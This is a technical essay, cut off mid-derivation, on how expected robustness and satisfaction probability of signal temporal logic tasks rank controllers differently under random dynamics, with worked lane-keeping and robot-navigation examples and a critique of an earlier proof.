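# Expected robustness versus satisfaction probability under stochastic dynamics

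## How a temporal logic task scores a random run

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for describing what a system should do over time, with explicit deadlines and numerical thresholds. It can express tasks such as "stay within 2.25 metres of the planned path for the whole drive" or "reach the loading dock within 60 seconds and then stay there for 10". Applied to a record of a system's behaviour, STL gives a verdict (satisfied or violated) and a number, the robustness ρ, which measures by how much the behaviour met or missed the task. Engineers use ρ to design and test controllers for robots and vehicles.

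Most such systems are partly random, so the same controller produces different runs of the same task, with different values of ρ. Choosing the best controller therefore requires a way to compare distributions of ρ. One option is to maximise expected robustness, the average of ρ over all runs. Another is to maximise satisfaction probability, the share of runs that meet the task. The two often rise together, but they can favour different controllers.

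### Writing the task down

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL. Its basic statements are predicates, which compare a number describing the system at one instant with a threshold, such as "the speed is below 20". "Not", "and" and "or" combine predicates in the usual way. Temporal operators apply a statement over a time interval. "Always between *a* and *b*" means the statement holds at every moment from *a* to *b* time units from now, and "eventually between *a* and *b*" means it holds at least once in that window. "Until" requires one statement to hold up to the moment another becomes true.

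Most of the logic's expressive power comes from nesting operators. In a later paper, Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal that must settle after a trigger. Whenever the trigger rises, the signal's absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. This requirement puts an "always" inside an "eventually", and both are inside another "always" because the trigger may rise at any time.

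A task can be specified in temporal logic instead of through a hand-written reward function. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-written rewards and human demonstrations cannot define long, composite tasks concisely. They also point to reward hacking, where a learner collects the reward without doing what the designer intended.

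### From a verdict to a margin

A handful of rules turn any formula into a number. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use them in this form:

| Formula | Its robustness ρ |
|---|---|
| a quantity *f* is below a threshold *d* | *d* − *f* at that moment |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
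| always φ, over an interval | the minimum of ρ(φ) over the interval |
| eventually φ, over an interval | the maximum of ρ(φ) over the interval |

So "always" picks out the worst moment and "eventually" the best one.

*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) evaluates trained steering controllers on the task "always keep the cross-track error within 2.25 m". The cross-track error is the distance between the car and the path it should follow. At any moment, the margin is 2.25 minus the error. "Always" takes the minimum of these margins, so the run's robustness ρ is 2.25 minus its largest error. If three runs have largest errors of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.0 m, their robustness values are 1.75, 0.25 and −0.75. The average is about 0.42, and two of the three runs satisfy the task.

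The minimum doesn't reflect how long a deviation lasts. A car that reaches 2.0 m off the path for an instant and a car that drives 2.0 m off the path the whole way both score 0.25.

Nested formulas are scored the same way, starting with the innermost part. Aksaray and colleagues consider a ten-minute mission in which an agent must visit regions A and B every three minutes. For each starting minute from 0 to 7, one takes the agent's best score for A and its best score for B over the next three minutes, and keeps the lower of the two. The mission's score is the lowest of these results. One of their signals scores 0.35. In another, the agent misses B in the first three minutes, so the signal scores −1 however well the agent does afterwards. Both regions are one unit wide, so an agent can get at most 0.5 units inside either one, and no signal can score above 0.5. The lane-keeping score also has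 a maximum, which is 2.25 for a perfect drive.

### What the sign and the size mean

A run satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. Logicians call this property soundness. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) proved it for metric temporal logic, the real-time logic that STL extends with numerical predicates.

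The robustness ρ of a run shows whether the run satisfies the formula, except when ρ = 0. Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, gives the example of a signal *x* that equals 5 exactly. The formula "*x* is at least 5" is true and its negation is false, yet both have ρ = 0. When the probability that ρ = 0 is zero, as it usually is with continuous noise, the satisfaction probability is the probability that ρ is positive.

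The size of ρ is also informative. Fainekos and Pappas define a signal's robustness degree as the largest disturbance it can tolerate before its verdict changes. They proved that if each predicate measures a true distance to its threshold, every signal that stays inside a tube of radius |ρ| around the original gets the same verdict. In the lane-keeping example, the run with ρ = 0.25 would still satisfy the task if a disturbance shifted the car's error by less than 25 cm at every moment of the drive, and the run with ρ = 1.75 could tolerate shifts seven times as large.

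For a satisfied formula that applies only "and" and "always" to its predicates, such as lane keeping, the tube is the widest possible, so ρ is the exact margin. With "or" and "eventually", ρ can be smaller than the true margin. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and the task "always be between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". Any signal that stays strictly between −2 and 2 satisfies this task, so the true margin is 2. But the rules treat each interval separately, and the distance from 0 to the nearest edge is 1 in both, so ρ is 1. The error is cautious because ρ understates how far the signal is from violating the task.

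ρ accounts for disturbances in the signal's values but not directly for delays, which limits everything built on it. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, show that when two signals perform the same task, one can be more robust to shifts in value and the other more robust to shifts in time.

ρ is also limited because it depends on how the designer writes the predicate. "The error is at most 2.25" and "the squared error is at most 5.0625" are true of the same runs, but the second version scores the three example runs at 4.81, 1.06 and −3.94. The satisfaction probability stays the same, while the average of ρ changes from 0.42 metres to 0.65 square metres. Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, treat the choice of this function as part of the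 formula. This seems right, because a designer who optimizes an average of ρ has chosen a scale, whether or not they thought about it.

### When the dynamics are random

Randomness can enter in several places. In the lane-keeping simulations, Lindemann and colleagues randomized the car's starting position and heading and added noise to the steering. In another of their examples, a delivery robot follows a fixed route, but the locations of the areas it must avoid are not known exactly. Bartocci and colleagues study chemical reactions in cells, where molecules meet by chance and two copies of the same system can end up in quite different states.

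The standard model for choosing actions under such conditions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes.

A policy for an STL task often needs more than the current state, which is enough for most problems of this kind. Aksaray and colleagues point out that if an agent must visit A before B, whether it should now head for B depends on whether it has already been to A. The right action also depends on the time left. An agent just outside its target should go straight in if the deadline is one step away, but can take a detour if the mission has just begun. The policy therefore needs some history and a clock as inputs, which increases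 the number of states. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, describe this growth as intractable for general long tasks with nested operators, and replace the raw history with a more compact memory built from an automaton and its clocks.

The policy and the starting conditions together determine the probability of every possible run. Each run has a robustness value ρ, so the policy has a distribution of ρ. Anything a designer might want to maximize is a feature of this distribution.

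"Always" takes the minimum over time within a single run, and expected robustness then averages the resulting scores across runs. Averaging across runs first can hide failures. Suppose a controller produces two kinds of run equally often. In one, the car is 3 m from the path at second 4 and 0.5 m away at all other times. In the other, the same deviation happens at second 8. Every run leaves the lane and scores −0.75, so the expected robustness is −0.75. If we instead average the errors across runs at each moment, the worst average error is 1.75 m, which gives a score of 0.5 even though the controller fails on every run. In general, the average of the minima can never exceed the minimum of the averages.

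### Four ways to summarize the distribution

Expected robustness and satisfaction probability each reduce the distribution to one number. Value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), both from finance, summarize its lower tail. Both need a level α, the share of runs that counts as the bad tail. The table gives all four summaries for the three lane-keeping runs, treated as equally likely and with α = 1/3, and then for the same runs with the worst error raised from 3 m to 10 m.

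| Summary | Definition | Worst error 3 m | Worst error 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected robustness | average of ρ over all runs | 0.42 | −1.92 |
| Satisfaction probability | share of runs with positive ρ | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| VaR at level α | α-quantile of ρ: at most a share α of runs fall below it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CVaR at level α | average of ρ over the worst share α of runs | −0.75 | −7.75 |

Larger values are better in every row. Much of the literature instead treats −ρ as a cost and writes the level as β = 1 − α. For instance, Lindemann and colleagues study a discharging capacitor whose voltage must stay below 1 from two seconds onward, and report a value-at-risk (VaR) of about −0.38 at β = 0.9. On the scale of ρ, this is a VaR of about 0.38 at α = 0.1, so at most one run in ten has a margin below that value.

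A designer can also require the satisfaction probability to be at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk budget, and maximize something else. This requirement is called a chance constraint.

Bartocci and colleagues simulated a chemical system that settles into either a high or a low state, with the task of eventually staying above a threshold of 300 molecules. The satisfaction probability was about 0.46, and the average ρ was −53. The runs formed two separate humps, with an average ρ of +170 for the satisfied runs and −240 for the violated ones. Weighting these two averages by 0.46 and 0.54 gives the overall average, up to rounding. Neither the overall average nor the satisfaction probability reveals the two humps by itself. A system that usually misses by a modest amount could have the same average, and one that hovers around the threshold could have the same satisfaction probability.

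The delivery robot example shows that routes with similar average robustness can differ in the tail. With the map known exactly, four of the six routes that Lindemann and colleagues compare have the same robustness, 0.25. They then made the positions of the two forbidden areas random and sampled 15,000 cases. Two of those four routes still had almost the same average robustness, about 0.24 and 0.25. But at α = 0.025, the VaR of one was still 0.249, while that of the other was somewhere between 0.09 and 0.18, so the second route has less margin when the map is wrong.

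### Why the summary is a choice of reward

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to look for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of its rewards, so choosing a summary of ρ means choosing a reward. A learner maximizes expected robustness if it receives ρ at the end of each run, and satisfaction probability if it receives 1 for a satisfied run and 0 for a violated one.

Aksaray and colleagues note that neither reward is defined until the run is long enough to judge, but Q-learning, the standard algorithm they use, requires a reward after every action. VaR and CVaR can't be expressed as the average of a per-run reward fixed in advance, because which runs count as the worst depends on the policy, which the learner is still changing.

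## What maximizing average robustness rewards

A learner that receives ρ at the end of each run can raise its average reward by satisfying the task more often, satisfying it by a wider margin, or failing by a smaller one. Because the average combines all three, a policy that satisfies the task less often can still earn a higher average reward if its successful runs have wide enough margins.

### The price of a wider margin

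Let *p* be the satisfaction probability, m⁺ the average ρ of the satisfied runs, and m⁻ the average depth of the violated runs, written as a positive number. Weighting each group by its share of the runs gives

E[ρ] = p·m⁺ − (1 − p)·m⁻

where E[ρ] is the expected robustness. Bartocci and colleagues state this formula for the case where no runs score exactly zero. They consider the two group averages better indicators of how strongly a system satisfies or violates its task than the overall average, which can be large even when *p* is small.

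Rearranging the formula gives E[ρ] = p·(m⁺ + m⁻) − m⁻. Two policies that fail equally badly on average have the same expected robustness when p·(m⁺ + m⁻) is the same. So if the average margin of the successes, m⁺, grows by a small amount Δ, *p* can fall by about p·Δ/(m⁺ + m⁻) without lowering expected robustness.

In the lane-keeping task, ρ is 2.25 m minus the car's largest distance from its path. Suppose a controller succeeds on 95% of drives, with an average margin of 1 m when it succeeds and an average miss of 0.5 m when it fails. Its expected robustness is 0.925 m. A second controller with the same average miss but an average margin of 1.1 m has the same expected robustness at a satisfaction probability of only 0.95 × 1.5/1.6, or about 0.89. The extra 10 cm of margin on successful drives offsets an increase in the failure rate from 5% to 11%.

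Maximizing expected robustness can sacrifice more satisfaction probability when failures are shallow than when they are deep. If both controllers missed by 10 m when they failed, the second would need a satisfaction probability of about 0.94 to match the first's expected robustness. Shallow failures can still be dangerous because ρ measures distance rather than damage, and a car 10 cm over the line can still hit an oncoming truck.

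The formula also weights the success margin m⁺ by *p* and the failure depth m⁻ by only 1 − *p*, so as a controller succeeds more often, its expected robustness depends more on the margin of its successes and less on the depth of its failures. At 95% success, increasing m⁺ by 1 cm raises the average as much as reducing m⁻ by 19 cm. At 99% success, the equivalent reduction in m⁻ is 99 cm.

### Adding up every threshold

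Another way to compute the same average shows that a score of zero has no special status in it. Pick a value R_min that no run scores below and a value R_max that no run scores above. A run's ρ equals R_min plus the length of the stretch of thresholds between R_min and ρ, all of which the run exceeds. Averaging over runs, each threshold *x* counts in proportion to the share of runs that exceed it:

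E[ρ] = R_min + ∫ P(ρ > x) dx, with *x* going from R_min to R_max

We can check this with the three earlier lane-keeping runs, which scored 1.75, 0.25 and −0.75. Two of the three exceed every threshold from −0.75 up to 0.25, which contributes 1 × 2/3. One of the three exceeds those from 0.25 up to 1.75, which contributes 1.5 × 1/3. The sum is 1.17, and adding R_min = −0.75 gives 0.42, the same average as before.

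Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, use this integral in a proof about policies that maximize expected robustness. (Their printed version adds the part below zero where it should subtract it. The form above is the correct one.)

P(ρ > *x*) is the probability of satisfying a version of the task in which every predicate must hold with a margin of *x*. In lane keeping, P(ρ > 0.5) is the chance of staying within 1.75 m of the path instead of 2.25 m, and P(ρ > −0.5) is the chance of staying within 2.75 m. Expected robustness adds up the chances of success over a range of tighter and looser limits, weighted equally, while satisfaction probability uses only the 2.25 m limit the designer specified.

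An experiment by Bartocci and colleagues traces this curve. In a chemical system, they moved the threshold from 50 to 600 molecules in steps of 10 and simulated 10,000 runs at each setting. Plotting satisfaction probability against average robustness gave an S-shaped curve with a correlation of about 0.84. The shape follows from the integral. Raising the threshold by 10 lowers every run's ρ by exactly 10, so the average falls in a straight line, but the satisfaction probability follows P(ρ > *x*), which barely changes where few runs have ρ near *x*. When they varied a reaction rate instead of the threshold, the relation was close to a straight line and the correlation rose to 0.97.

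Equal increases in a run's robustness add equally to the average, whether or not they affect satisfaction probability. Raising a run's robustness from −0.01 to 0.01 adds 0.02 to its score, as does raising it from 1.50 to 1.52, but only the first change turns a failure into a success.

The curves also show when the two objectives can rank two policies differently. If, for every threshold, one policy is at least as likely as the other to exceed it (first-order stochastic dominance, in economics), then its average robustness and satisfaction probability are both at least as high. So a policy can have the higher average and the lower satisfaction probability only if the curves cross.

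### Three policies and three winners

Consider three policies whose curves do cross. Each has only two possible scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Policy | Usual ρ | Otherwise | Expected robustness | Satisfaction probability | CVaR at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (90% of runs) | −1 | **1.7** | 0.90 | −1 |
| B | 0.5 (99% of runs) | −0.1 | 0.494 | 0.99 | **0.44** |
| C | 0.01 (99.5% of runs) | −20 | −0.09 | **0.995** | −0.99 |

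In lane keeping, A might be a controller that steers hard. On nine drives out of ten it stays within 25 cm of the path, and on the tenth it overcorrects and goes a metre outside the lane. B strays up to 1.75 m from the path but almost never leaves the lane, and when it does, it is 10 cm outside. C drives along the edge of the lane with a centimetre to spare, and on five drives in a thousand it goes 20 m off the road.

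The averages follow from the decomposition:

- A: 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7
- B: 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.494
- C: 0.995 × 0.01 − 0.005 × 20 ≈ −0.09

The CVaR here is the average robustness over the worst tenth of the runs. For A, these runs are all failures at −1, so the CVaR is −1. For B, they include all the failures, which are 1% of all runs, and ordinary successes, which are another 9%, so the CVaR is (0.01 × (−0.1) + 0.09 × 0.5)/0.1 = 0.44. For C, 0.5% of all runs are at −20 and another 9.5% are at 0.01, so the CVaR is −0.99.

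Each measure picks a different winner. Maximizing expected robustness selects A, maximizing satisfaction probability selects C, and maximizing CVaR at this level selects B.

The threshold curves show that A's higher average comes from thresholds between 0.5 and 2, which correspond to lanes much narrower than the real one. A exceeds these thresholds on 90% of its runs and B never does, which adds 1.35 to A's average relative to B's. B is more likely than A to exceed each threshold from −1 up to 0.5, including zero, but this adds only 0.144 to B's average relative to A's.

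A could also perform much worse before losing its lead in average robustness. With the same two scores, it would still match B's average if it succeeded on only 49.8% of its runs. It would also match B if it kept its 90% success rate but missed by 13 m instead of 1 m when it failed. A designer who maximizes expected robustness accepts both trade-offs, probably without noticing.

C shows the opposite problem. Its satisfaction probability is half a percentage point higher than B's, but its failure is 200 times as deep. If leaving the lane at all means a fatal crash, C is the best of the three, because depth no longer matters. Otherwise it is hard to imagine anyone wanting C in a car, and its negative average robustness reflects this.

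### Two ways a high average can mislead

The first way, which A illustrates, is to succeed by a wide margin on most runs and occasionally fail badly. In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) train learners on trees that combine STL formulas into sequences, alternatives and parallel tasks, and they compute the reward from the tree's robustness. They note that under this reward, a policy that usually succeeds by a large margin and otherwise fails can outscore one that always succeeds by a small margin. A safe policy can lose its advantage even when its margin isn't small. One that scored exactly 1.7 on every run would never fail, but its average would only tie with A's.

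Average robustness E[ρ] gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability p. No satisfied run can score above the task's maximum M, and violated runs never score above zero, so E[ρ] is at most p·M, and p is at least E[ρ]/M. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove this for a reward that also includes discounting and a penalty for unsafe moments, and they call the bound loose when the system is random.

The bound is loose for lane keeping, where M is 2.25. A's average of 1.7 guarantees a satisfaction probability of at least 0.76, but the true value is 0.90. B's average guarantees only 0.22, but the true value is 0.99. To guarantee 95% this way, a controller would need an average ρ of about 2.14, so its largest error on a drive would have to average 11 cm or less. Hardly any controller with realistic noise would meet that requirement, and many of those that fail it almost never leave the lane.

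The second way to get high expected robustness is to satisfy the specification by a wide margin on a minority of runs and often violate it on the rest. Bozkurt and colleagues give this as their reason for not optimizing expected robustness in random environments. Their learner maximizes satisfaction probability instead, and they report expected robustness only as an extra measure of the result.

This can happen even in lane keeping, where the maximum score limits the effect. A controller could stay within 5 cm of the path on 30% of drives and drift 10 cm out of the lane on the other 70%. Its expected robustness would be 0.3 × 2.2 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.59, which is higher than B's 0.494, even though B fails on only 1% of drives.

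The problem is worse in tasks where ρ has no maximum. If the task is to stay at least 5 m away from an obstacle, ρ is the smallest distance minus 5, which keeps growing the farther away the robot stays. A run whose smallest distance is 100 m scores 95, so the average is still positive if 94 other runs each come a metre too close and score −1. In such tasks, a positive average, however large, doesn't guarantee any particular satisfaction probability.

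One repair is to cap the score. Lindemann and colleagues clip ρ to a fixed interval when they estimate CVaR from data, because their error bounds require a limited range. They argue that this loses little in practice, since any run above a high enough ceiling is a robust success anyway. That is true for the tail of the distribution, but the choice of ceiling can change which of A, B and C has the highest average. With successes capped at 0.5, A's average drops from 1.7 to 0.35 and B overtakes it. If the designer clips both successes and failures to within 0.01 of zero, the averages become 0.0080 for A, 0.0098 for B and 0.0099 for C, which is the same ranking as their satisfaction probabilities. Clipping therefore gives a range of objectives between average robustness and satisfaction probability, and the designer chooses one by deciding how much margin is enough.

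### Why the minimum inside "always" doesn't prevent this

Each drive's score in both examples is already a minimum over time, because "always" keeps only the worst moment of a run. This makes robustness pessimistic within a drive, but expected robustness averages those minima across drives, so good drives can offset bad ones. A's bad drive correctly scores −1, but its nine good drives each score 2 and outweigh it in the average. Likewise, the other controller's successful drives offset its failures on 70% of drives.

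Blocking the trade completely would require taking the minimum over runs as well. Policies would then be ranked by their worst possible run, and B would come first with −0.1 against −1 and −20. But under noise with no upper limit, such as the bell-shaped noise in many models, almost every policy has some extremely unlikely run that goes arbitrarily badly. Comparing worst possible runs then can't separate good policies from bad ones, which is one reason to average over some share of the worst runs instead.

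The usual robustness score takes the minimum over time, so it depends only on the most critical point of a run. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) object to this in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* and propose a score that rescales all signals to a common range and averages over time. If an "always" task holds throughout, the score is a kind of geometric mean of the margins at all time steps. If the task fails at any step, the score is the sum of the violations divided by the number of steps.

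This score was designed for systems without randomness, where it rewards a controller for keeping a good margin at every step. Averaged over random runs, it would let smaller gains in margin offset a failure. Suppose a run of 100 steps has a margin of 0.5 at every step but one, where the margin is −0.5. The usual score, which is the minimum margin, is −0.5, while this score is −0.005. If the margin at the odd step is 0.01 instead, the run succeeds, and it scores 0.01 under the minimum but about 0.49 under this score. Brief failures therefore barely lower the average, and narrow successes score almost as high as wide ones. Expected robustness can still trade failures for margin when it uses the minimum, but each failure then counts at its full depth.

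### The case for the average

The best reason to maximize expected robustness, despite these problems, is that it gives near misses a higher score than worse failures. Jones and colleagues explain this with a simulated robot that has to visit a blue and a green region every four time steps. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a route that almost does this gets 0, just like a route that goes nowhere near either region. The learner then searches more or less at random until it finds a complete success, which can take very long if few policies succeed. If the reward is the robustness ρ, the near miss gets "partial credit" in the form of a less negative score, and the learner can improve on it. In their simulation, the learner with the all-or-nothing reward didn't find a successful policy in the time it had.

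Varnai and Dimarogonas, in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, describe robustness as a general form of reward shaping, meaning that it adds guidance to the reward so that a learner improves faster. On this view, ρ may be a good reward to learn from even if the designer ultimately cares about satisfaction probability. But this argument is only about learning speed, and doesn't show that the policy with the highest average ρ is the right one to deploy.

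Robustness scores also distinguish between paths that succeed. Jones and colleagues show two robot paths that complete the same navigation task. One passes through the centres of its target regions and scores 0.3, while the other only clips the corner of a region and scores 0.05. Both paths count equally toward satisfaction probability, although the first can better withstand disturbances that the designer's model leaves out.

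Another advantage of the average is that it penalizes deep failures, as C's last place shows. But this penalty is weighted by 1 − *p*, which is small when failures are rare. C's 20 m excursions lower its average by only 0.1. If its ordinary drives had a margin of 1 m instead of 1 cm and the excursions stayed the same, its average would be about 0.9, well above B's.

Finally, the average can still rank policies when no policy can do the task. Suppose a robot must reach a dock within 30 seconds, but the dock is 60 m away and the robot's top speed is 1 m per second. Every policy has a satisfaction probability of zero, so, as Jones and colleagues point out, maximizing that probability returns an arbitrary policy. Staying parked scores as well as driving towards the dock. With *p* = 0, expected robustness is −m⁻, and maximizing it sends the robot straight towards the dock, so it ends up about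 30 m short instead of 60.

When a task is impossible, maximizing average robustness rewards getting as close as possible only on the requirement with the lowest score. Suppose the robot must also stay at least 2 m away from people. The score for the whole task is the smaller of the two margins. The dock margin is −30 at best, and the margin for people is only −2 even if the robot drives into someone, so the best possible score is −30 whether or not the robot hits anyone. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this problem shadowing. When a task joins several requirements with "and", the minimum doesn't reflect changes in any requirement except the worst one. An impossible deadline can therefore remove the penalty for breaking a safety rule, and the average doesn't show that this has happened.

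### Units set the exchange rate

The robot example compares values that are all in metres. Many tasks combine requirements in different units, such as a distance and a speed, so the minimum compares numbers with no common scale. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that the resulting score has no direct physical meaning, and that this limitation comes from standard STL robustness.

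The choice of units can change which policy has the higher average robustness. Suppose a run's robustness is the smaller of its lane and speed margins. One policy always keeps a lane margin of 0.5 m and stays 2 m/s below the speed limit, while another always keeps margins of 1 m and 0.8 m/s. With the lane margin in metres, the policies score 0.5 and 0.8, so the second ranks higher. In centimetres, the lane margins become 50 and 100, so the speed margins set the scores and the first policy ranks higher, by 2 to 0.8. Both policies satisfy the task on every run, whichever unit is used.

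Scaling all the margins by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, because the minimum and the average scale by that factor too. But rewriting a single predicate can change how much a failure lowers the average. A matches B's average at a success rate of 50% when the lane-keeping rule is written in metres, but needs 71% when the equivalent rule uses the squared error.

Chalupa and colleagues suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range, so that the margins become fractions and the comparison no longer depends on whether distance is measured in metres or centimetres. A tenth of the distance range then counts the same as a tenth of the speed range, and whether that is reasonable depends on the task.

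## Does maximizing average robustness also maximize the chance of success?

A designer who only cares about success might still train a controller on average robustness, hoping that this also produces the highest satisfaction probability. In 2015, Jones and colleagues proposed that maximizing expected robustness is typically more effective than maximizing satisfaction probability, and supported this with two simulations and a proof for one class of tasks. In 2016, the same five researchers, with Aksaray as lead author, repeated the comparison with a different learning method, and robustness training again performed better.

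The simulations are good evidence that robustness helps a learner find successful policies sooner. They don't show that the policy with the highest average robustness is also the most likely to succeed, and the proof of that claim contains an error.

### The two comparisons

Jones and colleagues simulated a robot that moves up, down, left or right between the cells of a grid, with a random error in its heading. They trained one policy to maximize satisfaction probability and another to maximize expected robustness, using the same number of training runs (episodes) for each. They then simulated each policy without the random exploration used in training.

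Their easier task was to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then not revisit one for four. After 300 episodes, both policies satisfied it on every test run. Their average robustness was also similar, at 0.23 for the policy trained on probability and 0.26 for the one trained on robustness. Jones and colleagues found this unsurprising. A robot deep inside a region is both more likely to stay there and further from the edge, they argued, so the same behaviour does well on both measures. (Oddly, this explains a task of staying in a region, while the formula they print asks the robot to leave it.)

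The harder task, described in the previous section, was to patrol a blue and a green region. After 1,200 episodes, the policy trained on robustness satisfied the task in every test run, while the policy trained on probability never did.

Aksaray and colleagues used an agent that can move in eight directions or stay put, and that reaches the intended cell with probability 0.93. The easier task was to reach a corner region of a six-by-six grid within seven steps. The harder task was to visit two single-cell regions, A and B, within every two-step window of a longer mission on a four-by-four grid.

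| Study and task | Episodes | Satisfaction probability, trained on probability | Satisfaction probability, trained on robustness | Average ρ, trained on probability | Average ρ, trained on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, reach a region | 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.229 | 0.262 |
| Jones and colleagues, patrol | 1,200 | 0 | 1 | −0.643 | 0.105 |
| Aksaray and colleagues, reach a region | 1,700 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 1.497 |
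| Aksaray and colleagues, patrol | 2,000 | 0.732 | 0.936 | 0.084 | 0.422 |

In the 2016 reachability task, the two policies succeed equally often but end up in different places. Aksaray and colleagues score the agent at the centre of its cell. Three of the region's four cells score 0.5 and the far corner scores 1.5, so the average scores show that one policy usually stopped just inside the region while the other went on to the corner. The corner is one diagonal move further and the agent had enough time to reach it, so going there did not reduce the success rate.

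The 2016 patrol is a weak test of whether the two objectives conflict. A and B are one cell each, so an agent that visits them is always 0.5 from the edge, and every successful run scores exactly 0.5. A policy therefore can't give up some successes to get wider margins in others. Apart from the success rate, the average depends only on how badly the failed runs miss. The published figures imply that failed runs missed by an average of 0.72 after robustness training and 1.05 after probability training.

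### Faster learning, not a better target

No policy can have a higher satisfaction probability than the one that maximizes it. So if a learner trained to maximize it reaches 0.732, and another policy for the same agent and task reaches 0.936, the learner has not found the maximizing policy. Jones and colleagues say much the same about their patrol result, which they call counterintuitive at first. They point out that training on probability is guaranteed to give a satisfaction probability at least as high as the alternative's only with infinitely many learning trials.

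Both papers attribute the gap to the partial credit for near misses described in the previous section. Partial credit matters more when success is rare. Suppose an untrained robot completes a patrol by luck once in 10,000 runs. A learner rewarded only for complete success then has an 89% chance of getting no reward in 1,200 episodes. If the robot succeeds by luck once in 20 runs, the learner will probably get its first reward within a few dozen episodes, and partial credit adds little. This fits the results, since the two objectives produced similar satisfaction probabilities in both reachability tasks and very different ones in both patrols.

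The training settings probably widened the gap. In the 2015 patrol, the chance of trying a random action started near 1 and shrank by 10% at each iteration, so it was below 1% after 44 iterations. In the easier task, it shrank by only 0.5% at each iteration and was still 22% at iteration 300. The patrol, where successes were rarest, therefore got much less of the random exploration that a learner without partial credit depends on to find its first success.

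Aksaray and colleagues shrank the learning rate instead, multiplying it by 0.95 after each episode. The learning rate sets how far a new observation moves the learner's estimates. After 90 episodes, each observation moved an estimate less than 1% of the way towards the new value, but training continued for another 1,900. The theorem they cite for the convergence of Q-learning requires the learning rates to add up to infinity, but theirs add up to 19. Their results after 2,000 episodes are therefore weak evidence of what either objective would produce in the long run.

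A detail of the 2015 algorithm also points to a failure of learning. After each episode, the algorithm works backwards through the run. For an "eventually" task, it values each step at the larger of that step's score and the estimated value of carrying on. If scores are 0 or 1, this rule gives exactly the satisfaction probability, but with robustness scores it can underestimate expected robustness. Suppose the robot's current position scores 0.1, its next position will score −1, and the one after that will score 1 or −1 with equal chances. The run's robustness is its best score, which is 1 or 0.1 with equal chances and averages 0.55. But the rule values carrying on at 0, the average of 1 and −1, and so records 0.1. The probability learner therefore failed even though its target was correct, while the robustness learner found a policy that always succeeds despite its slightly wrong target.

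If the gap comes from learning speed, it should shrink with longer training. In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained for 10,000 episodes with rewards modelled on the 2016 rewards. Their learning rate fell below 1% after about 4,550 episodes. They also changed both objectives to allow for delays. One policy maximized the probability that a run would still satisfy the task if delayed by a step or two, and the other maximized the run's expected worst-case robustness under such delays.

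In 1,000 test runs of a patrol task, the policy trained on probability succeeded 64.8% of the time and the one trained on robustness 65.7%. In a reachability task, the figures were 96.7% and 95.7%. Wang and colleagues call the differences statistically insignificant, but their learning curves suggest that robustness sped up training on the patrol task. This is consistent with partial credit mainly affecting training speed, although the tasks and objectives differ from the earlier ones. The success rates of about 65% on the patrol task may also mean that neither policy was fully trained.

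More training episodes don't help much once the learning rate is close to zero. In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020) trained an agent to maximize probability alone on a patrol task with the same two regions but a larger grid. They gave the agent a more compact memory and 10,000 episodes, but still cut the learning rate by 5% after each episode. The trained policy succeeded on 68% of test runs. When they relaxed the task, the success rate was 82% with a visit required every four steps and 84% with one required every five.

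### The proof and the step that fails

Jones and colleagues also tried to show that the two objectives agree in principle. Their Proposition 1 covers tasks of the form "eventually ψ", where ψ is a condition that a short stretch of the run can settle. They divide the space into cells and define a state as the recent sequence of cells, long enough to judge ψ. For "eventually be in the goal region", the current cell is enough. The proposition rests on three assumptions:

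1. Each state settles whether ψ holds. In the goal-region example, no cell lies partly inside the goal and partly outside it.
2. Robustness can't fall below some value R_min or rise above some value R_max.
3. States nearer the goal score at least as well as states further away. Distance is the number of moves to the goal, and it becomes negative inside the goal, so deeper states have lower distances. If one state has a lower distance than another, it must be at least as likely to exceed any given robustness score.

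The proposition says that under these assumptions, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability.

In their proof, Jones and colleagues represent each run by the best state it reaches and split the runs into successes and failures. This gives the formula from the previous section, E[ρ] = p·m⁺ − (1 − p)·m⁻, where *p* is the satisfaction probability, m⁺ the average margin of the successes and m⁻ the average depth of the failures. They then differentiate with respect to *p* while holding m⁺ and m⁻ fixed. The derivative, m⁺ + m⁻, is positive, and from this they conclude that any policy change that raises expected robustness must also raise *p*.

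But a change of policy can alter all three quantities. For a small change, written with Δ,

ΔE[ρ] ≈ (m⁺ + m⁻)·Δp + p·Δm⁺ − (1 − p)·Δm⁻

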